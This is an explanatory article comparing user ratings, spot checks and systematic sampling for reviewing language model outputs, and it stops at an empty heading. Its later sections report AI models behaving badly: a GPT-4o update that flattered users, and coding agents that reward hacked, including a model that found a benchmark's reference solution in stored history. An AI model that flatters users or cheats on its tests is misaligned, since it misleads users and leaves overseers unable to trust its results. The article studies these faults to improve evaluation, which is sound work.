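# Manual human review of language model outputs: user surveys, spot checks and systematic sampling compared

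## What is human review of model outputs, and what forms does it take?

In human review of model outputs, people read what a language model produces and judge it against some standard. A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then writes text in answer to a prompt. The best-known ones run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others work as "agents", which carry out longer tasks by running commands and editing files, so an output can be a single reply or a long series of actions. A transcript is the stored record of a conversation or of an agent's run. A fault is anything in an output that fails to meet the reviewer's stated standard, such as a wrong date, an insult, a bug in a program or a refusal of a harmless request.

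Developers review outputs to decide whether a model is fit to release, and outside evaluators do it to check the developers' judgement. Some collect ratings from users, some have a few experts try the model and read its outputs, and others draw a planned sample and pay people to label it. These methods are all called "human evaluation", but *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review by researchers at Tufts University and a US Army research centre, argues against grouping them together. A lawyer who rates a legal analysis, a user who reports being satisfied and an online worker who compares two chatbot answers are measuring different things.

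### Why people still read outputs

Developers test models automatically wherever they can, because automatic grading is fast, cheap and repeatable. It works when a program can recognise a right answer, but it works badly for ordinary prose. Older metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, cite research in which these scores correlated poorly with human judgement. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still reverse the central fact. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that creative tasks may have no reference text to compare with.

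Even for computer code, which can be checked by running it, human review can find problems that automated tests miss. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source projects and passes each proposed patch (a change to the code) if the project's tests succeed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared those test results with human judgement. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches by AI agents without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted, even after an allowance for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The maintainers objected to the style of some patches, while others broke other code or did not fix the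 problem. The agents had one attempt each, without the feedback that a human contributor gets, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about what current agents can do.

In an earlier and much smaller study with similar results, METR (2025) gave 18 programming tasks to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, but when staff read 15 of its attempts, including four that had passed, they judged none ready to merge. Poor documentation was a frequent reason, which illustrates the general difficulty of writing tests for qualities such as the clarity of an explanation.

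Automatic graders also make mistakes that people have to catch. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several problems, including that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the researcher's corrections, and with a less restrictive set-up for the agent, the score was 95%. Anthropic says it doesn't take any evaluation score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

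A grader can still have flaws after people have checked it. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, three people independently checked the problem description and tests for every item in SWE-bench Verified, using written criteria. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* nevertheless lists that benchmark among those with flawed items. A test written to validate one particular change can reject other correct solutions. Model judges, language models that grade other models' outputs, also need to be checked against human labels.

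### Who or what chooses the outputs

A busy chatbot produces far more text than anyone can read, so every review covers only a selection of its outputs. The three main methods differ in who or what chooses that selection.

User feedback comes from users who choose to rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or answer a survey. Usually, they do neither. Anthropic calls such feedback "sparse and self-selected" and adds that it leans towards severe problems and that users rarely explain what went wrong. But it comes from real use, which no tester can fully imitate.

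In a spot check, the checker chooses what to examine. For example, an engineer might open a few transcripts that look interesting, or an expert might spend an afternoon talking to a new model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what staff call "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers try each new model before launch and judge whether its replies seem helpful and respectful. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs, also counts as a spot check when the testers choose what to try, even if the exercise is large and well organised.

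In systematic sampling, a stated rule determines which outputs the reviewer reads. The reviewer starts from a sampling frame, a list of the outputs available for selection, and draws from it in a way that gives each one a known chance of being picked. The rule might be to take one conversation in every thousand from last week, or 200 at random from each language. The chances need not be equal, but the reviewer must know them to calculate how far the result is likely to be off by chance. *Explorations in Non-Probability Sampling Using the Web*, a paper from Statistics Canada, sums up the long-standing problem with samples that lack known chances as self-selection bias and a lack of methods for estimating precision. A larger sample does not remove the self-selection bias, because even a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings come only from users who chose to rate.

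Some practices combine methods or can be mistaken for a different one. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their feedback and usage, but the users still decide which replies to rate. In its study of 18 tasks, METR randomly chose one run per task to read, but it did not choose the tasks at random. It kept only those for which the original programmer had written tests, and it warns that these may be more clearly defined than programming work in general.

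### Who judges, and in what form

The choice of outputs leaves open who reads them. Specialists can read the conversations that users complained about, and crowd workers, whom companies recruit online for small paid tasks, can label a random sample. Between those two stand contractors who do such work for longer and with more training. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* ties the choice to what the reviewer wants to know. Clinical safety needs clinicians, because other readers miss small but dangerous errors. Whether an answer was useful to the person who wanted it is something that person may judge better than any specialist. (How far raters agree with each other is a separate matter, for which researchers use statistics such as kappa.)

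The judgement itself can take several forms:

- A score places the output on a scale, say from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. It records degrees, but one rater's 3 may be another's 4.
- A yes-or-no verdict, such as acceptable or unacceptable, is easier to agree on when the line is sharp. It throws away everything in between.
- A paired choice puts two replies side by side and asks which is better. People who struggle to use a scale consistently can often do this, though the winner of a pair may still be bad.
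- A rubric is a set of written criteria, which raters apply one by one. It replaces an overall impression with narrower questions.
- A free comment lets the reader write down anything, including things that no one thought to ask about.

The kind of judgement reviewers are asked for can change the apparent result, even when the reviewers and the outputs stay the same. METR asked its maintainers to accept each patch or request changes, give a reason, estimate how close the patch was to being acceptable, and comment in their own words. The patches included 47 that human programmers had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but rated around 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable.

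### Finding a fault and measuring one

People review model outputs to find faults that nobody has named yet and to measure the prevalence of known faults, meaning the share of all outputs that contain each one. These two purposes are easy to confuse.

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a guide for companies that build products on these models, places systematic measurement after a first round of red teaming. Testers start by exploring freely and recording whatever looks wrong. The team uses their notes to draw up a list of harms, with definitions and examples, and later testers probe for those harms and add new ones. The guide also warns against treating individual examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is. Microsoft splits the work between two teams in the same way. Its AI Red Team finds issues and passes them to a Responsible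 AI Measurement Team, which works out how much of a threat each one is.

The warning is easy to forget. Suppose a tester gets five insulting replies out of a chatbot in an afternoon. She has shown that the model can produce insults, which may be reason enough to fix it. But she chose prompts she thought might work and tried variations on the ones that did, so dividing five by the number of prompts doesn't measure how often ordinary users get insulting replies.

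Not every review should use a random sample. If a fault occurs once in ten thousand conversations, a random sample of a few hundred will most likely miss it, but a tester with a good hunch may find it in minutes. Social scientists also choose some cases deliberately. *Sampling Part 2*, a chapter of a university textbook, recommends choosing extreme or anomalous cases to improve theories. Finding faults and counting them also call for different forms of judgement. A reader looking for the unexpected needs room for free comment, while counting requires a fixed definition so that different readers count the same thing.

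### Before release, in live use, and for training

Before release, reviewers work mostly with prompts they or their colleagues invented. At OpenAI in 2025, a new version of a model went through automatic evaluations, expert spot checks and safety tests, and then an A/B test with a small number of users. Once a model is in general use, reviewers can read what people actually ask it, but any fault they find has already reached someone. Anthropic recommends sorting through user feedback constantly and reading a sample of transcripts every week. It suggests reserving structured studies with trained raters for checking model judges and evaluating subjective qualities.

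People also rate outputs to produce training data. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it, the developer has the model write responses, rates them using a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Human preferences can supply such signals. Kraus and Kroll note that the usual method collects many preferences, but along only one dimension. It records which reply a rater preferred, but not whether the reason was accuracy, tone or length.

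Rating outputs for training is much like rating them for evaluation, and the same rating can be used for both. If raters favour confident wrong answers, an evaluation based on their ratings will be misleading. Training on those ratings may produce a model that gives more confident wrong answers, and similar raters are likely to approve of that model in a later evaluation.

### How a review goes wrong

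Survey researchers have long sorted errors by where they arise. *TED-On* (2019), which adapts their scheme to data from online platforms, separates errors of representation, where the sample does not represent the whole, from errors of measurement, where the researcher has poorly defined or recorded the thing of interest. In model review, a measurement error can come from a bad standard or from a reader misapplying a good one, so it helps to treat the sample, the standard and the reader's judgment as three separate sources of error.

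**Reviewers can miss errors because of how outputs are selected.** A team that reads only conversations with a thumbs-down will not see false answers that pleased the user. Random sampling prevents this only for conversations in the sampling frame, the list from which the sample is drawn. If that list leaves out conversations in Portuguese, reviewers won't see any of them, even if the sample is perfectly random.

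A reviewer can misjudge an output by missing a fault or by flagging something that is fine. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives the example of a non-expert who finds a medical answer coherent and reassuring and misses a dangerous omission. In terms borrowed from medical testing, a reviewer's sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs she flags, and her specificity is the share of sound outputs she passes.

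Suppose a reviewer reads 200 replies, of which 10 contain an invented quotation, a prevalence of 5%. She flags 8 of the 10 faulty replies, a sensitivity of 80%. She passes 171 of the 190 sound replies and wrongly flags the other 19, a specificity of 90%. She therefore reports 27 faulty replies, or 13.5%, which is nearly three times the true share, and 19 of the 27 flags are false alarms. When a fault is rare, even a modest error rate on the many sound replies can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

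The 47 human patches show how large this error can be among experienced reviewers. If every patch that a project once accepted counts as sound, the maintainers' specificity was 68%. METR adjusted for this by expressing all its results relative to that 68% baseline. Without the adjustment, the average gap between the tests and the maintainers would have been 35 percentage points instead of 24.

**The review criteria omit the fault.** In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it, although some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

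High agreement among raters does not show that they are measuring the right thing. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers succeeded in making their raters consistent, but the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, and adding more raters would have confirmed the result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. It says that repeated measurement can show how stable a set of judgements is, but that evidence from outside the review is needed to show whether the judges are right and whether the standard covers what matters.

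## What do users' ratings and surveys show, and what do they hide?

People who use a chatbot already read its outputs, so a developer can collect their judgements at almost no extra cost. Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button takes a second, and if the company stores the rating with the transcript, staff can later see what the user was reacting to. Some products occasionally show two replies to the same message and ask the user to pick one. Others include a short survey, which might ask for a score from 1 to 5 when a conversation ends.

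Researchers also survey people outside the product about their use of chatbots, or have them talk to a model and then rate it. On public voting sites like Chatbot Arena, the best known, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The sites use these votes to rank the models.

### How many users respond

Most users ignore the rating buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. They examined nine weeks of logs from spring 2025 for a random sample of 372 users who had made more than ten requests. These users sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, roughly one rating for every two users.

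Two older chatbots got more user feedback. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of a public chatbot's users, who had agreed to share their conversations, used the thumbs buttons at least once. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes a chatbot in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, where the platform asked users for a score at the end of each conversation.

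| Chatbot and period | Form of feedback | Replies rated | Conversations with a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's internal coding assistant, March–May 2025 | Thumbs buttons | 0.6% | 2% |
| Public chatbot, August–November 2022 | Thumbs buttons | 4.8% | 19% |
| Alexa Prize chatbot, November–December 2017 | Score from 1 to 5 at the end | – | 43% |

These were different products with different users, so the table can't isolate the effect of asking, though a direct question probably gets more answers than a button people can ignore. The wording of the question also matters. Amazon asked how users felt about speaking with the chatbot again, and 40% of those who answered gave it a 5. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020), which also used conversations from the 2017 competition, found no correlation between users' final scores and the approval or annoyance they expressed during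 the conversation. Ratings may also differ from accuracy, because a person can enjoy a conversation full of mistakes or get a correct answer and not want to come back.

A survey of users can lead readers to badly overestimate how many replies get a rating. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 people about feedback features in chatbots, and 400 of them (76%) went on to the questions for those who had used thumbs up or down. In Google's logs, the rate was 0.6%. Both figures could be accurate, because the survey counted people who had ever pressed a button, while the logs counted replies. If every user rated one reply in 180, at random, about three-quarters of them would have rated something by their 250th reply.

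Users also react in their own words without being asked. Nam and her colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of programmers' messages and found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of them, more than 13 times the rate at which they used the buttons. About 7% were negative and 1% positive, perhaps because users have to complain to get a better answer but can leave once they have a good one. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) counted conversations instead of messages. It looked at the first 1,000 conversations with more than one exchange in each of two public collections, and found feedback in 454 and 485 of them.

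This source of feedback also has gaps. The classifier in the Google study often mislabeled pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to separate them from the programmer's own words. Its labels then matched human labels for 75% of a sample. The method also needs a second message from the user, and about a third of the conversations had only one, so it misses programmers who leave after a useless first answer.

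### What users know that other reviewers don't

One programmer in the Google study thanked the assistant because its suggestion had fixed a build error. The programmer had presumably run the code in the project where it had failed. A paid rater who saw only the conversation could judge whether the suggestion looked sensible, but would have to reconstruct the project to learn whether it worked. Users have similar knowledge about less technical tasks, such as which paragraph has to stay in when they ask for a shorter version of a letter.

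Users also bring real tasks, leaving out details and changing their minds halfway through, so their complaints are useful for finding faults even when very few people complain. Nam and colleagues recommend their method for this reason, as a way to find conversations worth reading and not as a complete measure of satisfaction. They found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones, so a team with few explicit complaints could also start with the long conversations.

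Complaints are most informative about faults that a user can see in the reply itself. Users of the 2022 public chatbot gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of its messages. They marked 1.04% of all messages as nonsensical and 0.85% as off topic, with much smaller shares marked as inappropriate or for other reasons. There was no separate category for false statements. The 0.1% marked inappropriate could mean that such messages were rare, or that most people who received them did not report them.

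More than a quarter of that chatbot's conversations counted as adversarial, meaning that over 5% of their messages had been flagged. Some of the people rating a public chatbot may be trying to make it misbehave, and they may give it a thumbs-up when it does.

### How self-selection distorts the average

Survey statisticians have an exact expression for the error that arises when people choose whether to respond. Suppose that each reply has a value *y*, the rating its user would give if she rated it, and a probability *p* that she does rate it. With many replies, the average among the ratings received is the mean of *p* × *y* divided by the mean of *p*. Subtracting the true mean of *y* over all replies leaves

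error = Cov(*p*, *y*) / mean(*p*)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If users who would give high ratings are also more likely to respond, the covariance is positive and the average is too high. If unhappy users are more likely to respond, it is too low.

The same formula applies to estimates of how common a fault is. Let *y* be 1 for a reply with the fault and 0 for a reply without it, so that the mean of *y* is the fault's prevalence. Suppose 2% of 100,000 replies contain the fault, and users rate 3% of the faulty replies and 1% of the others. The company then receives ratings for 60 of the 2,000 faulty replies and 980 of the 98,000 others. The fault appears in 5.8% of these 1,040 rated replies, nearly three times its true prevalence. The formula divides the covariance, 0.000392, by the mean response probability, 0.0104, which gives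 an error of 3.8 percentage points.

Collecting more ratings would reduce chance error but wouldn't correct the wrong estimate. With 1,040 ratings, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. With a hundred times as many, the margin would shrink to about 0.14 points, but the estimate would still be 5.8%.

A low response rate does not by itself bias the average. If only one user in a thousand responds, but for reasons unrelated to the reply, the covariance is zero and the average is right apart from chance. However, small differences in response rates matter much more when few people respond. In the example, the two groups' response rates are 3% and 1%. If they were 52% and 50%, also two percentage points apart, the fault would appear in 2.1% of rated replies, which is close to the true rate.

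If the company knew the two response rates, it could correct the distortion by counting each faulty rated reply as 33 replies and each sound one as 100. But to work out the rates, it would need to know how many unrated replies contain the fault, which it can't learn from the ratings.

When a company compares two versions of a model in an A/B test, the error cancels only if it is the same for both versions. It may differ, because a change to the model can also change who responds. If a warmer version encourages pleased users to click, for example, its share of thumbs-up will rise by more than its users' satisfaction.

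Measured satisfaction can also rise over time because dissatisfied users leave. In the Google study, programmers with more negative sentiment in the first few weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following weeks. The correlation was weak, at 0.15, and the researchers don't claim that bad experiences caused people to stop. But the effect on a survey could be large for a product that people can easily abandon. If 80 of 100 users are satisfied and half of the other 20 leave, satisfaction rises from 80% to 89% without any improvement in the product.

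### Public voting sites

Voting sites remove one kind of bias, since voters don't know which company's model they are reading until they have voted. Chatbot Arena reports the results on a scale like the one for chess players, on which the gap between two scores corresponds to a chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means model A should win about 64% of its comparisons with model B. A lead of 20 points means about 53%, so a model can rank clearly above another and still lose almost half of their comparisons.

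The scores describe which answers the site's visitors prefer, on prompts they choose to type. Neither the visitors nor their prompts are a random sample of chatbot users and their work. Voters may also have less at stake than ordinary users. Someone with a broken program will find out whether an answer fixes it, but a visitor who typed a question just to compare two models may never check either answer. Confident prose and tidy formatting are then likely to influence the vote more than they should.

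A published score also tends to be too high when a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points above the true value. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Chatbot Arena for letting a few large developers test versions privately and choose which scores to publish. The site's operators replied that they invited every developer to submit models, and that it wasn't unfair if one developer chose to test more than another.

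Equal access to repeated testing would resolve the complaint about fairness, but the highest of several noisy scores would still be too high on average. New votes on the released version would correct that, but developers could still use repeated testing to find the version that best suits voters' taste. This is a problem if voters' taste is a poor guide to quality, a concern that applies to every kind of user feedback.

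### Faults that users like

Self-selection matters more when users don't dislike the faults they encounter, as is often the case with sycophancy. The best-known example is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, but experiments give clearer evidence because researchers can control which users are flattered.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post about a personal dispute in which other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers randomly assigned them to read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the second, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had been instructed to treat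 their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But in the live conversations, the sycophantic replies also made them 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Many participants seem not to have noticed the sycophancy. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as "fair" or "objective", about as often as participants described the other chatbot that way. Asking users whether a reply was objective would therefore not have distinguished the two chatbots.

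*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Sycophancy affected participants' view of the dispute in both cases, so labelling a reply as AI-written probably doesn't protect people much.

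These ratings are limited evidence that people prefer flattery. The difference in rated quality was about half a point on a seven-point scale. More importantly, the live experiment compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Someone could prefer flattery to that without preferring it to a balanced answer.

A later study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), included a balanced answer. In it, 500 people discussed a personal situation with three chatbots labelled only A, B and C. One was sycophantic and affirmed the user's views, one challenged them, and one offered several perspectives without taking sides. After three exchanges with each, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic chatbot as the one they most wanted to keep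 talking to, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. So a large minority preferred something other than flattery, and some of them valued the disagreement. The conversations were very short, though, and all about personal matters, so there is no reason to expect the same proportions among people who want help with a spreadsheet.

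Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether people's opinion of flattery changes with experience. Over three weeks, participants had twelve conversations with one of the three chatbots, while a control group had none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their dealings with other people than the neutral group, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, the measure was exploratory, and the researchers had deliberately chosen topics where validation might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Still, ratings collected after each conversation would not have shown this drop in satisfaction.

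### Ratings of harmful conversations in real use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related faults outside the laboratory. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked when they wrote the paper. The study grades two kinds of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The first is that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, and the second is that the user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. In a severe case of the first kind, the model might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot or present invented information as fact.

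Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If there are 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers assumed, that would be 76,000 a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

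These figures come from classifications by Claude models, which the researchers used for reasons of scale and privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. In validation tests, the first step kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems, and over 95% of the grades fell within one level of a human's. Being within one level is a generous standard on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" case graded "severe" would pass. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. Using a Claude model to judge conversations with Claude may also have affected the results.

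To study changes over time, the researchers had to switch to conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones. They sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe problems rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

That figure can't be taken as the rate for Claude's users in general. The researchers point out that people choose which conversations to rate, and that problematic ones may be over-represented. The cause of the rise is also unclear. Users may have grown more comfortable disclosing personal troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. Newer models may also have made fewer plain mistakes, so that complaints about mistakes fell and other problems made up a larger share of the ratings.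 A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within the high-risk topics.

Users gave higher than average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems. This fits the experiments but is weaker evidence about cause. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who bring a chatbot their personal troubles may also be more generous raters. The pattern held across different subjects, though, so the mix of topics does not explain it.

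A smaller group of conversations contained signs of actual harm. Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted on the model's words against their own values, often expressing regret, but above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. Someone who loses a friend after sending a message the chatbot wrote can tell that something went wrong, but someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to rate the conversation poorly.

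A team that reads only the conversations users disliked will underestimate a fault that users tend to approve of, whereas in the earlier example rated replies exaggerated the fault. Suppose again that 2% of replies contain a fault, that users rate all replies equally often, and that they approve of 80% of the sound replies they rate but 90% of the faulty ones. Only 1% of the replies with a thumbs-down will contain the fault, half the rate the team would find by picking replies at random.

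### Is approval evidence of what users want?

A defender of user ratings could argue that people who enjoy being agreed with are telling the developer what they want, and that the developer shouldn't overrule them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) offers some support for this. It analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Some users had caught the chatbot flattering them, for instance by giving it ideas they knew were bad. Others, who were dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation, deliberately sought its affirmation. Noshin and colleagues argue that trying to remove sycophancy entirely may be misguided.

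Those users also chose to post, and the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the study can't show how common either attitude is. It does show that users who approve of a reply haven't always been fooled by it. If someone asks for encouragement before an exam and gets it, the reply isn't faulty just because it was kind.

People want several things from a chatbot, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between them. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be from an AI system or from someone close to them. They valued understanding and validation much more from people than from AI, and practical advice about equally from both. Yet when participants chose between the three chatbots, a majority picked the one that flattered them, and those who did tended to say that it understood them. The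 two studies had different participants, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. But a developer who relied on the importance ratings would build a different chatbot from one who relied on the choices.

Approval is good evidence that a reply pleased the user, but much weaker evidence that the reply was true or that the user will be glad of it next month. Developers can learn more about accuracy and lasting value by asking narrower questions and asking them later, for example whether the user followed the advice and would do so again. Fewer people will probably answer, and those who do will be self-selected.

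## What can a spot check find?

An expert can check how a model behaves by talking to it or by reading what it has already written. When she talks to it, as OpenAI's staff do in their "vibe checks", she can follow up an odd answer at once by rewording the question or starting again to see whether it happens twice. But she finds only the faults that her own prompts provoke, and her prompts are probably clearer, and her conversations shorter, than those of ordinary users.

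When a reviewer browses stored transcripts, she chooses only which ones to open. Users wrote the prompts in live conversations, and benchmark designers wrote them in tests of agents. She will see requests she would never have thought of and, in live conversations, how the user reacted. But she can't ask the model anything further, so to pursue a hunch she has to find similar transcripts or go back to trying the model herself.

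### Error analysis

Casual browsing often leaves nothing behind but an impression. Error analysis is a more disciplined way of reading, which software teams adapted from qualitative social research. *AI Evals*, a guide that Shreya Shankar and a colleague compiled from questions asked by the engineers and product managers they teach, describes it roughly as follows:

1. Collect about 100 transcripts that cover different kinds of users and tasks. A team without users can invent queries and run them through its system.
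2. Read them and write free notes on anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view. It is usually enough to note the first fault in each transcript, because an early mistake often causes later ones.
3. Group similar notes into types of fault.
4. Count the transcripts that contain each type.
5. Keep reading until new transcripts neither reveal a new type nor change an existing one.

The notes should include problems that aren't the model's fault. If a shop's chatbot reports that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader writes that down even if the chatbot can't look up the link. She works out the causes later, which lets her read more transcripts.

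A language model can help group the notes and look for similar cases, but the guide recommends annotating at least 30 transcripts by hand first, because early suggestions from a model can bias the reader. The guide offers these numbers as opinions from practice, and they may not suit every product. The counts show which faults were most common in the batch, but not how common they are in real use, because the team deliberately picked a varied batch that overrepresents unusual conversations.

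### Criteria that change during the reading

*AI Evals* also advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading any outputs. This advice rests partly on *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study in which nine people who use language models in their work tried out a tool for building automatic checks. The sample task was to extract names from 100 tweets. Participants graded some outputs as good or bad, and the tool chose checks that agreed with their grades.

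Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. These participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

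Some of this drift happens because reviewers learn from the outputs. One participant hadn't considered whether the model should extract "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike until both versions turned up. But a change from "all" to "most" could mean that a reviewer has got used to the model's mistakes. If a team relaxes a criterion halfway through a batch, the second half will look better than the first even though the model hasn't changed. Some participants went back to correct earlier grades, and a team that wants to compare its counts has to do this for the whole batch. Another participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier ones.

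The study was small, and the participants were working on someone else's task, so they may have started with vaguer criteria than they would have for their own product. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) nevertheless builds on the idea that people discover criteria by reading. It adds that scoring a whole collection requires combining those criteria into rules that cover every item, including items unlike the examples that inspired the rules.

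### The chance of meeting a fault

Suppose a share *p* of all outputs contain a certain fault and a reader opens *n* of them at random. Each output is free of the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so if the draws are independent, all *n* are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that she meets the fault at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Prevalence of the fault | 30 outputs | 50 outputs | 100 outputs | 300 outputs |
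|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

A spot check of fifty outputs will usually reveal a fault that affects one output in twenty, but will probably miss one that affects one in a hundred. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a reviewer needs to read about 3/*p* outputs, where *p* is the fault's prevalence. That means 60 outputs for a prevalence of 5% and 3,000 for 0.1%. The outputs also need to be independent. Fifty replies from five conversations are less likely to reveal a fault than fifty from different users, because a model that goes wrong early in a conversation often stays wrong.

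The figures in the table are for a reader who recognises the fault whenever she sees it. If she recognises it only with probability *s* (her sensitivity), her chance of noticing it at least once falls to 1 − (1 − *sp*)^*n*. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of calculation to plan a review of agents' transcripts. Assuming that readers would catch 80% of flaws, ruling out a flaw rate of 5% would take about 75 transcripts without a find. For an automated scanner that caught only half, it would take about 120.

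A run of transcripts with no new faults is only weak evidence that the reader has seen every type. If 5% of transcripts contain a type of fault she hasn't yet seen, the formula gives a 36% chance that she will read 20 in a row without meeting it.

### Looking in the right place

A checker who knows the subject can do much better than the table suggests. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 0.1% of its conversations, and all of these are among the 1% about children's medicines. A random batch of 50 conversations has a 5% chance of including a wrong dose. But 10% of the conversations about children's medicines include one, so a pharmacist who suspects that topic and reads 50 of those conversations is almost certain to find a wrong dose.

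If she finds five, though, the 10% rate applies only to a group she picked because she expected trouble, and it is a hundred times the fault's prevalence across all conversations. To estimate that prevalence from the 10%, she would need to know what share of conversations the group makes up and how often the fault occurs outside it. If she also picked the most worrying titles within the group, she couldn't trust the 10% even as a rate for the group.

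Spot checks often start from a number that looks wrong. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company, which develops coding models, became suspicious when its model's score on one programming benchmark jumped but its other scores didn't. The model had found the reference solution in the project's stored history. After staff closed that loophole, they reviewed more samples and found other ways the model was cheating.

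A spot check that follows a clue, such as an implausibly high score, finds only the faults that produce that clue. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that cheat on programming and research tasks. On some tasks, staff looked for implausibly high scores and read those runs. They found cheating in three families of tasks, then read every run in those families and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced a high score.

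METR (2025) later released a collection of such behaviour, drawn from 10,919 transcripts, 2,690 of which people had reviewed. METR found the spontaneous cases through odd scores, keyword searches and reading, and produced others by instructing models to misbehave. The collection is useful for testing detectors, but the proportion of bad behaviour in it doesn't measure how often agents cheat in general.

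### What reading has exposed

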